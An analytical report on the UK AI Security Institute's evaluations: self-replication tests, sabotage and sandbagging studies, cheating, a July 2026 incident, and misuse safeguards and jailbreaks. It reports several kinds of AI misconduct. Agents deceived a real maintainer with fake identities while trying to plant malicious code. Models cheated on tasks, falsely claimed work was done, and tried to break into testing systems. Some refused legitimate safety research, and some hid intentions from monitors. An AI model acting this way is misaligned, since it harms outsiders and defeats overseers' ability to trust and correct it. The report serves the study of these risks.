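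AISI later criticised other researchers' tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its users do not share. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports some of the replies. Lynch, who worked on a study of blackmail by AI models, said the researchers had removed a model's other options until the harmful one was the best left, but that the model could still have accepted being replaced. This is a fair defence of the claim that a model can choose blackmail, though it does not help estimate how often a model would.

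In another demonstration, by Redwood Research, a highly capable model wrote code and deliberately inserted vulnerabilities, and a less capable model looked for them. The weaker model missed them about half the time. AISI took this as a sign that powerful systems might become harder to monitor as they improved.

### Breaking self-replication into parts

AISI could not safely test self-replication by releasing an agent onto the internet and waiting to see whether it spread. It would also have learned little about early models from such a test, because they would all have failed.

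In the May 2025 agenda, AISI described an alternative adapted from fault tree analysis, a method used in the nuclear and aviation industries. Engineers start with an accident and work out what would have to happen first, then do the same for each cause. AISI applies this method to dangerous capabilities, dividing each one into sub-capabilities until it reaches something it can test. It arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which one sub-capability can contribute to several larger ones but none depends on itself. Staff then build a test for each sub-capability, often with mock websites and networks.

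*RepliBench*, published in April 2025, is the fullest public example of AISI's agent testing. AISI concluded that an agent would need four capabilities to replicate by itself, and built 20 evaluations to cover them.

| Capability | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining its own weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
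| Obtaining money or computing power | Open a cloud account, or pass a simulated identity check | Models handled providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well but failed the identity check |
| Running on new machines | Deploy a working copy that can then deploy another | Models struggled |
| Keeping access to those machines | Build software that coordinates a network of machines | Models struggled to set up deployments that would last |

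AISI has given three figures for the number of tasks. Its RepliBench post gives 65 in the main text and 86 in a diagram caption, while the agenda, published a few weeks later, mentions a replication benchmark with 50. AISI does not explain the differences in either document. The agenda does not name RepliBench, and AISI says in it that details and results will follow "shortly", although it had already published them. That passage was probably written earlier, when the benchmark was smaller. The gap between 65 and 86 may come from counting harder versions of a task separately. The number of evaluations, 20, is safer to use because it is the same in both places in the post and in AISI's later work.

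AISI tested seven leading models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only nine with just the hardest versions of the tasks. A model can meet that standard with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt.

AISI argued that a model that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate itself, and that a developer could use this in a safety case. Success on every task would not prove that a model can replicate itself, because it would also have to perform the tasks in order and without anyone noticing.

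Even when an agent fails a test, concluding that it cannot replicate depends on AISI having thought of every route to replication. For example, an agent that persuaded a person to open a bank account for it would not need to pass an identity check. AISI acknowledged this limit by confining its claim to the model of replication it was considering, and it noted that agents might need human helpers to access the financial system.

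Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. They sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. Others noticed that their environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. The scores were harder to interpret because they partly reflected the models' inclinations.

### The later figures

In December 2025, UK AISI reported results for 11 of the 20 evaluations, covering a longer period. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These are average success rates, so they are not directly comparable with the April results, which allowed ten attempts.

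Models were still best at the early stages of self-replication, getting money and computing power, and worst at running copies of themselves and keeping access to machines. UK AISI thought they were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. Models had also become better at working autonomously in general. In late 2023 they almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40% of them.

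UK AISI defined self-replication as a model copying itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so". RepliBench does not test for this because each task tells the agent what to do. In April, AISI had cited research in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights elsewhere, and suggested that lack of ability might be the main thing preventing this outside the laboratory. If so, a rise from 5% to 60% removes part of that protection and makes it more important to know what models do when nobody has told them to replicate.

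### Why rare behaviour is hard to find

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In the agenda, AISI planned to test models for self-preservation, for attempts to get around controls or cause catastrophic harm, and for "instrumental behaviour", which usually means seeking things such as access or resources because they help with many goals.

Tests of whether an agent would misbehave are harder to design than tests of what it can do. A tester can show that an agent is able to copy a file by asking it to and seeing it succeed once. The tester who wants to know whether it would copy the file against its user's wishes has to give it the chance without suggesting it. Even if the agent behaves well, it might misbehave on the next run.

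The formula for repeated attempts at a task applies here too, and gives these chances of seeing no misbehaviour in a set of independent runs:

| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of missing it in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Testers who do 100 runs have about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a model with this fault would misbehave about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and companies run popular models on far more tasks than any tester can.

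Extra runs help only if the test includes the situation that causes the behaviour. A model that misbehaves only when it has access to its own training code will look safe in every test without that access. Testers can find rare faults more easily by searching for situations that provoke bad behaviour, but the result has the same weakness as Apollo's 70% figure, because nobody knows how often those situations arise in normal use. AISI said in the agenda that it would need new techniques for sampling low-probability behaviour.

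### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AISI published its first detailed propensity results in November 2025, in *Investigating models for misalignment*. It tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, and AISI looked for attempts to sabotage research meant to make future models safer. The agenda had already raised the possibility of such sabotage.

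Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe the method in full. They adapted Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model tests another. The testing model plays the user and invents the results of any commands the tested model runs. The researchers varied four features of each scenario:

- **The purpose of the research.** Some projects aimed to reduce a model's self-preservation or change its values, for example, and others to improve its mathematics.
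- **The work requested.** The model might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system.
- **The threat of replacement.** The research might alter the tested model itself or a different one.
- **Autonomy.** The model worked either alone or with a simulated user.

Changing one feature at a time lets researchers see which of them affects behaviour, which a single demonstration cannot do.

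The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, typically when the research would reduce models' autonomy or contribute to their own training. An open refusal is far less dangerous than secret sabotage, since the user knows about it and can give the work to someone else. Refusals also slightly weaken the main result, because a model that refuses a task at the start has no chance to sabotage it.

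The testing model caused some of the refusals because its instruction to look for misalignment sometimes led it to make harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a project on improving mathematics into one on teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them. The researchers removed that instruction for some of the ordinary research tasks.

The biggest doubt about the results comes from evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out any cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

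Souly and colleagues also asked models directly to tell tests from real work. They took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran similar tasks in the simulation. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the simulated surroundings were convincing, models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work because the tasks were unusual.

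Souly and colleagues argued that suspicion caused by the task may matter less, because a model given the same task in real life might be just as suspicious. This is plausible for sensitive research inside an AI company, but the argument would fail if the model could check in other ways whether its surroundings were real. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

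AISI called the results encouraging initial evidence. Souly and colleagues warned that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when very confident of escaping detection. They also tested only one kind of harm. The 2026 version of their study added OpenAI's GPT-5 and again found no sabotage, but they could not see that model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working.

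In April 2026 AISI added a test that gives the model a record of reasoning and actions that begin a sabotage attempt, then checks whether the model continues it. AISI still found no unprompted sabotage in newer models, but in the new test Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

One way to reduce the number of runs needed is to start the test with sabotage already under way. If a model begins sabotage once in 10,000 tasks and then continues 7% of the time, a tester would need more than 100,000 ordinary runs to expect one continued attempt. The new test would need about 14. But the 7% figure doesn't measure how often a model would begin sabotage.

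### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, threatens results such as RepliBench's, because the conclusion that a model cannot replicate depends on the assumption that each failure reflects inability. In the agenda, AISI said it was particularly concerned that sandbagging could delay precautions against a dangerous model. It said recent models had shown early signs of the abilities needed for sandbagging. It planned tests for several forms of the problem, including bad behaviour too rare to appear in a small sample and underperformance by a model that recognises it is being tested.

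By December 2025 UK AISI had confirmed that models, including openly available ones several generations behind the best, could subtly underperform when told to. It had not found a model doing so unprompted. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for reasoning about an intention to underperform and found none, although in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

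If the transcripts were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the true rate was probably below about one in 900. The second assumption is doubtful because the monitor looked for intentions that models had written out. UK AISI accepted that models might have sandbagged in ways its monitors could not detect. The detectors it tried were also less accurate on a more complex task with a larger model, possibly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from honest mistakes. That month, AISI published a study comparing ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

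### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas sandbagging makes it look less capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a task's goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

In cyber tests, models have to hack, but only within limits. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for the answer and attacking a computer that was not the target. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. AISI described its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor could miss attempts. More capable models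 did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI suspected that a model's training affects cheating more than its capability does.

AISI said that people check the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, as far as it knew, no cheating in those results had gone undetected. These checks take time, and there is little time before a release. AISI noted that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

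When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, though in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. If models can cheat without writing about it, the earlier finding that 2,700 transcripts contained no written plan to underperform is weaker evidence against sandbagging than it seemed. However, deliberate underperformance may require more explicit planning than taking a shortcut.

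In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage, but said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### The incident of July 2026

Four days after AISI published that account, agents in another of its cyber tests began acting against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

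In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages, some containing harmful code, and one left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left behind.

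The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance and the margin had been narrow.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
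| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not give a reliable rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used material from earlier runs, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

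In its demonstration, METR told an agent to deceive someone, but the agent could not finish setting up an email account. Less than three years later, in July 2026, one of the agents operated several false identities at once, although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

The May 2025 agenda had anticipated many of the individual behaviours:

| July 2026 | Closest subject in the May 2025 agenda |
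|---|---|
| Deceiving and pressing real people | Social engineering in cyberattacks, under human influence |
| Cooperation between separate agents | Planned tests of whether AI systems could coordinate or collude |
| Breaking limits to complete a task | "Reward hacking" by coding agents (scoring well in an unintended way), mentioned once under alignment |
| Harm to outsiders from an evaluation | None |

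AISI had been less accurate about where the danger would arise and why. Its agenda concentrated on agents working inside AI companies, but the agents in July were in AISI's own tests. The planned propensity tests were mostly about models that might work against their users by preserving themselves or escaping control. According to AISI, the agents in July acted as they did because they were trying to complete the task it had set. The sabotage tests of November 2025 would not have revealed this tendency to pursue assigned work too far, because they checked whether a model would secretly do its work badly.

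AISI also had a recent warning from the case it described on 21 July, which involved an impossible task, internet access and an agent that went outside its limits. AISI said that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

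Anthropic had a similar experience when it investigated separate incidents involving its own models, one of them Mythos 5. It found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and it could not identify a single cause in the model's training. This suggests that propensity tests in general, not only AISI's, were poor at predicting what agents would do in long, difficult tasks.

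AISI does not know when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. This matters because an agent that knew the maintainer was real has shown that it will deceive people to finish a task, rather than just misjudging its situation by thinking he was simulated. AISI said the evidence so far was mixed. It planned an independent review by METR, and in October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

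By September AISI was using simulations to test whether agents would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. It found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers can compare models by repeating a simulated attack many times without involving a real maintainer, but they still have to establish whether the agents can tell that it is a simulation.

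## Safeguards against misuse

AISI often switches off the developer's filters when it tests what an agent can do, as it did in the cyber tests of July 2026. The public uses the same models with the filters on, so how much a model helps a criminal depends on how hard its safeguards are to defeat as well as on its abilities.

### From testing safeguards to improving them

In February 2024 AISI made safeguards one of its four testing areas and described earlier work with Faculty AI, a British AI company. The testers tried a range of methods, from simple prompts to further training and more elaborate jailbreaks. Simple prompts defeated a model's safeguards immediately and produced help with a dual-use task. The more elaborate methods took a couple of hours, and AISI thought people with relatively little skill could use them. In some cases the safeguards did not react to a harmful request even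 without a jailbreak.

AISI named no models and gave no success rates, so the work shows that safeguards could fail but not how often. AISI did record roughly how long the attacks took. In the tests it published that May, it reported only how often models complied, and simple jailbreaks defeated every model with published safeguards results. Time became a more useful measure because a pass/fail result cannot separate strong safeguards from weak ones when every system fails.

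In October 2024, AISI still treated safeguards as a testing area. In its May 2025 agenda, it moved them to solutions research and gave the team the job of "understanding, evaluating, and improving" them. AISI had already helped companies improve their safeguards by telling them which attacks worked. It now also planned to work on the defences themselves, such as ways to remove a narrow harmful ability from a model without damaging its other abilities.

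### Five steps for evaluating a safeguard

Before the regrouping, the institute had published advice for companies that test their own safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post from February 2025, summarises a longer paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It asks a developer to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. If the usage policy forbids cyberattacks, for example, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent people from using the model for them. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind.
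2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and others, such as fixing newly discovered weaknesses, keep the rest working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for instance from red teaming or from tests on existing sets of harmful requests. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan to test again after release, because people will keep finding new jailbreaks.
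5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The institute saw value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

The first step is important because a company's claim that its safeguards are "robust" can't be tested until the company says what they should prevent and whom they should stop. The last step is weaker because the post sets no pass mark, so two companies could follow all five steps, get the same results and reach opposite decisions.

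### A safety case with a pass mark

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) shows how a company could argue that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. Three of the paper's six authors worked at AISI. The example is a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed level.

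The developer first tests its safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent what someone would ask on the way to causing harm, and red teamers try to get them answered. Each answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer then plots how many requests each red teamer got answered against the time they spent evading the safeguards. Banning the red teamers would interrupt this test, so the developer tests account bans separately and adds the time a banned user would lose.

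The next stage converts time into risk:

*expected damage per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success*

The average accounts for how long different novices would keep trying. Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up part of that time. A novice who spends 45 of 90 days evading safeguards has the same modelled chance of success as one who has an unrestricted assistant for 45 days.

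In a hypothetical example, novices make 20 attempts a year, each lasting 90 days, and each success causes £1 billion of damage. The developer limits added damage to £100 million a year.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | £20 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | £400 million | £380 million |
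| Safeguards cost attackers 45 days | 0.4% | £80 million | £60 million |
| Safeguards cost attackers 20 days | 1.2% | £240 million | £220 million |

The developer can release the assistant if the red team's results imply a delay of 45 days. But if real attackers need only 20 days, the assistant is well over the limit, and the developer could not tell this from its own results.

The developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any harmful request) suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, so responding within a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow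 for a harm that someone could cause within days, a problem the researchers left open.

The full argument depends on several claims, and some have better support than others:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' assessment of capability tests | It also helps skilled groups, or opens a route that the experts missed |
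| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert judgement | There are too many routes to cover |
| The red team is at least as capable and motivated as the novices | Hiring for skill, large payments for success, no shares in the company | The many users of a released model find something that a small team missed |
| The risk model errs on the side of caution | Expert judgement | There are too few real attacks to check the estimates against |
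| The developer will correct problems within a month | Its written policy | The fix fails, or the company is reluctant to restrict a profitable product |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its written policy, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them | The company weakens them itself |

Much of this evidence is expert judgement or the company's own promise. Clymer and colleagues called their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admitted that some of its assumptions were false, though they thought a developer could make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the assistant does not change the number of attempts. If it encouraged enough people to double the attempts from 20 to 40, the third row of the earlier table would show £160 million of damage, £140 million more than without the assistant. The developer would then have to withhold the assistant,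 even though the safeguards worked as measured.

The approach still improves on a jailbreak score alone, because a reviewer can see which estimate the decision depends on and challenge it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as one of several options. A company could instead argue that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, or that society can withstand the misuse.

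The wider field has not agreed on any of these methods. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. Its recommendations include making results comparable between companies.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which AISI made with the security company Gray Swan AI, tests safeguards in agents, which can act on a harmful request. Most earlier tests had looked at chatbots that answer questions. *AgentHarm* has 110 basic tasks, spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm such as fraud, harassment and terrorism. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint, for a total of 440. The agent uses imitation tools, such as a fake email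 program, so its actions don't affect the outside world.

AgentHarm measures both refusals and how much of the task the agent completes, with marks for specific steps such as sending a message to the right address. A jailbreak that confuses a model may stop it from refusing but leave it unable to do anything useful, and counting only refusals would make this look like a success for the attacker. Each task also has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

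These were the results for four models of 2024, first with a plain request and then with a publicly known jailbreak adapted for agents:

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

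In AgentHarm, Mistral Large 2 almost never refused harmful tasks even without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak made little difference. It made the other three models much more harmful. On the harmful tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9%. In its April 2024 tests, AISI had checked only whether jailbreaks damaged answers to harmless questions. AgentHarm measures performance on the harmful tasks themselves, which is stronger evidence of how capable a jailbroken model remains.

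Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a simple defence by adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Under the jailbreak, it cut GPT-4o's harm score from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 29.4%, but barely affected Mistral Large 2's. These reductions probably overstate the defence's effectiveness because the researchers had not adapted the jailbreak to the new instruction, as a real attacker could.

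By May 2025 AISI was using AgentHarm in its pre-deployment tests. Because 30% of the tasks are private, AISI can compare a new model's results on the public and private tasks. If the model refuses the public ones much more often, its developer may have trained it on them.

However, a good score applies only to a narrow set of conditions. The tasks are all in English, and the user makes only one request in each. The requests are also openly malicious, whereas the fraud study of February 2026 found that models gave more help when a request looked harmless.

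### Attackers who are not the user

AgentHarm covers attacks by the user. The agenda also covers attacks in which a third party takes over an innocent user's system. The attacker might plant material in the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read (prompt injection). An attacker with access to a model's weights might alter them. AISI was concerned that a hijacked agent could leak sensitive information or do large amounts of harm.

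Refusal training is a poor defence against agent hijacking because the planted instruction may be harmless in itself. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward a file, but an attacker could steal the file by putting the same request in an email that the agent reads. The agent therefore has to work out whose instruction it is. AISI planned a public competition in which people would try to hijack agents, and described it as the first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) to focus on this problem.

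### Models that anyone can download

In March 2025 AISI explained that filters, user vetting and later fixes are largely infeasible for open models, whose weights are public. Users can run the model on their own computers without the filter, and the developer has no accounts to ban and no way to update old copies. Refusal training remains in the model, but users can remove it with further training.

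The safety case above cannot work for such a model, since its developer cannot restrict access a month after release. The main alternative is to ensure the model lacks the dangerous ability. Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data or try to remove that knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. In December 2025 UK AISI reported early evidence that filtering could prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but said it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice. Unlearning has looked less promising, and Clymer and colleagues described the existing methods as fragile.

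Safeguards on closed models are still worth having because they give defenders time to adapt. UK AISI called this an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers cannot yet use it cheaply. For cyber tasks, the buffer was only about half a year by July 2026.

### Monitoring over time, and the skill of the attacker

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a criminal who splits a project into innocent-looking questions. The agenda therefore includes "asynchronous" monitoring, which examines conversations after they happen and can look for patterns across them. It may identify the user before they have everything they need, though it cannot stop the first harmful answer.

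Misuse is hard to detect accurately because nearly all users are innocent. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are planning serious harm. If a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct. That error rate may be acceptable if an alert leads to a closer look, but not if it leads to a ban. AISI wanted tests of safeguards to measure costs and inconvenience to users, which a detection rate leaves out.

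The institute also planned "human jailbreaking studies" of how people's background, training and collaboration affect their ability to defeat safeguards. These could fill a gap in the safety case, which assumes that paid red teamers are better at this than novices. If experts were ten times faster, a safeguard that delayed them for a day would delay a novice for ten days. But if novices could do nearly as well by copying methods from the internet, the time experts took would be a much less cautious estimate of how long novices would need.

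### How much effort it takes

UK AISI's best-known figures on safeguards come from its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compared two leading systems released six months apart, testing both with requests related to biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

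The comparison is good evidence that a company can make its safeguards much harder to beat, but weaker evidence of a general trend, because it covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found that some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that the same model was often easier to attack on subjects outside biology. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

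More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attack. In data from a public competition on agent security, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

The expert took seven hours to find a jailbreak, but if someone who finds one posts it online, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it. The safeguard's practical value therefore depends on how quickly the company notices the attack and fixes the weakness, which the expert's time does not measure.

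Standard jailbreaks made almost no difference to the results of the 2026 fraud study. This is still consistent with UK AISI's finding that it could break every system it tested, because the fraud study did not have experts develop new attacks for each model. Together, the two results suggest that off-the-shelf jailbreaks had become less useful for some crimes, while skilled attackers and people with open models could still get help.

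### Can the institute judge what it helped to build?

In October 2024 AISI wrote that outside evaluators often had legitimacy because of their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and that they could also improve safety as a "constructive partner" to developers. The agenda combines these two descriptions in the phrase "independent technical partner to labs".

AISI has good reasons to advise companies on their safeguards as well as test them. Whoever has just broken a safeguard usually knows best why it failed, and a score alone gives the company little help in fixing it. Companies also have more reason to give AISI access if they get useful advice in return.

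How far this threatens AISI's independence depends on the kind of help it gives. If AISI reports a flaw and the company fixes it, the testers can still succeed by finding the next one. But if AISI helps design a defence, a later failure reflects badly on its own work. Most of the help it has described publicly has involved reporting flaws. For example, it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. But AISI later named those classifiers among the measures behind the progress in safeguards, so its own testing may have contributed to the progress it was reporting.

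AISI published the five principles with a template for companies to fill in, and its staff helped write the example safety case. If a company follows that guidance and asks AISI to review the result, even honest reviewers may miss the problems that the guidance left out.

Clymer and colleagues proposed that members of a company's red team should be paid for breaking the safeguards, and should not own shares in the company or gain substantially from the model's release. AISI's government funding protects it from the most obvious financial conflict, but it still needs companies' goodwill. Khlaaf's objection to industry partnerships therefore applies especially to AISI's work on safeguards.

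UK AISI's statement that it had defeated every system is some evidence that it has not been lenient with its partners. But it did not name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison or say which recent ones were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, so the public cannot tell which companies have neglected their safeguards. The institute's own principles suggest a partial remedy, which is to have outsiders collect or check the evidence. AISI could ask another organisation to test any safeguard it had helped to design, and publish a list of the companies it had advised.

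## Societal impacts, human influence and societal resilience

AISI's work on societal impacts concerns people who use AI for ordinary purposes, such as choosing a career or following the news, rather than the malicious users whom safeguards are meant to stop. This area changed more than any other between 2024 and 2025. AISI first tested whether models were biased, then turned to how talking to a model affects people, and later added research on how society comes to depend on AI.

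### The bias experiments of February 2024

In February 2024 AISI reported experiments on "representative" bias, or how a model depicts groups of people, and "allocative" bias, or how it distributes opportunities among them.

AISI staff repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which had found that image models produce stereotypes and exaggerate real differences between groups. They gave the same prompts to newer and more varied models and kept the first 12 images from each. These models made better pictures but still produced stereotypes. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

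Staff kept the first 12 images rather than picking the most striking ones. But 12 images give only a rough idea of how common a stereotype is. If nine of them showed it, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 47% to 91%. The experiment could show that newer models still produced stereotypes, but not which model was worst.

For the second experiment, AISI wrote profiles of teenagers with various school subjects, hobbies and personalities. Staff then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, and asked a language model to recommend a career. These were the results for a teenager interested in French and history:

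| Parents | Diplomat | Historian | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% | 13% |

The design isolates the effect of the parents' background. This would be harder to do with records of real conversations, because richer and poorer teenagers may also ask different questions. AISI did not say how many times it ran each profile, but an 80-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance even with only 20 runs per profile.

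AISI gave figures from the experiment for only one profile and one unnamed model, so readers cannot tell whether the gap was typical. It gave no figures for the comparison between boys and girls. AISI chose career advice because bad advice could affect a person's earnings, but it did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. It also did not compare the model with human careers advisers, who might steer poorer pupils away from diplomacy too. If so, the model would be repeating an existing unfairness rather than adding one.

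### From bias to influence

AISI's shift from studying bias to studying psychological and epistemic effects also involved "grounding" its tests in realistic behaviour. The career test was already somewhat realistic, because the model played the user's friend and used details it had supposedly learned during the relationship, as some existing apps do. AISI was also setting up procedures for ethical oversight and data protection, because the new work needed human participants.

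AISI could have kept the two subjects together, for example by testing whether teenagers from poorer families lower their ambitions after receiving biased advice. Its blog listed no such study by late October 2026.

### The split of May 2025

In its research agenda, AISI divided societal impacts between two headings. Human influence covers what AI does to the people who talk to it, which AISI studies mainly in laboratory experiments. It named three risks:

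- overt persuasion, deception and manipulation
- "para-social" relationships, in which a user forms a one-sided emotional bond with an AI system
- imperceptible influence, in which a system subtly steers people for commercial or political ends.

AISI's example was a game for human and AI players. A "detective" tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them, and that player has been told either to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot can take either role, so AISI can measure both how well it lies and how well it reads people. The game is safe, but its players expect lies, unlike most victims of real deception. AISI's blog had listed no results from the game by late October 2026.

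Societal resilience covers the effects of widespread AI adoption on businesses, public services and the economy. AISI planned to track how organisations and individuals use AI and what comes to depend on it.

AISI's descriptions of the two headings do not mention bias, discrimination, privacy or trust in institutions, all of which DSIT had listed in 2023. Parts of these subjects return in other forms:

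| Listed in 2023 | Closest subject in May 2025 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | Whether advice on health, relationships or careers helps or harms users | Whether different groups get different advice |
| Systemic discrimination | AI in sectors where people cannot control or consent to its use | Whether it treats groups unequally |
| Loss of privacy | Whether a chatbot can manipulate users into revealing personal information | What companies do with data that users give them willingly |
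| Damage to democracy and trust in institutions | Influence for political ends, and disruption to institutions | Trust as something to measure |

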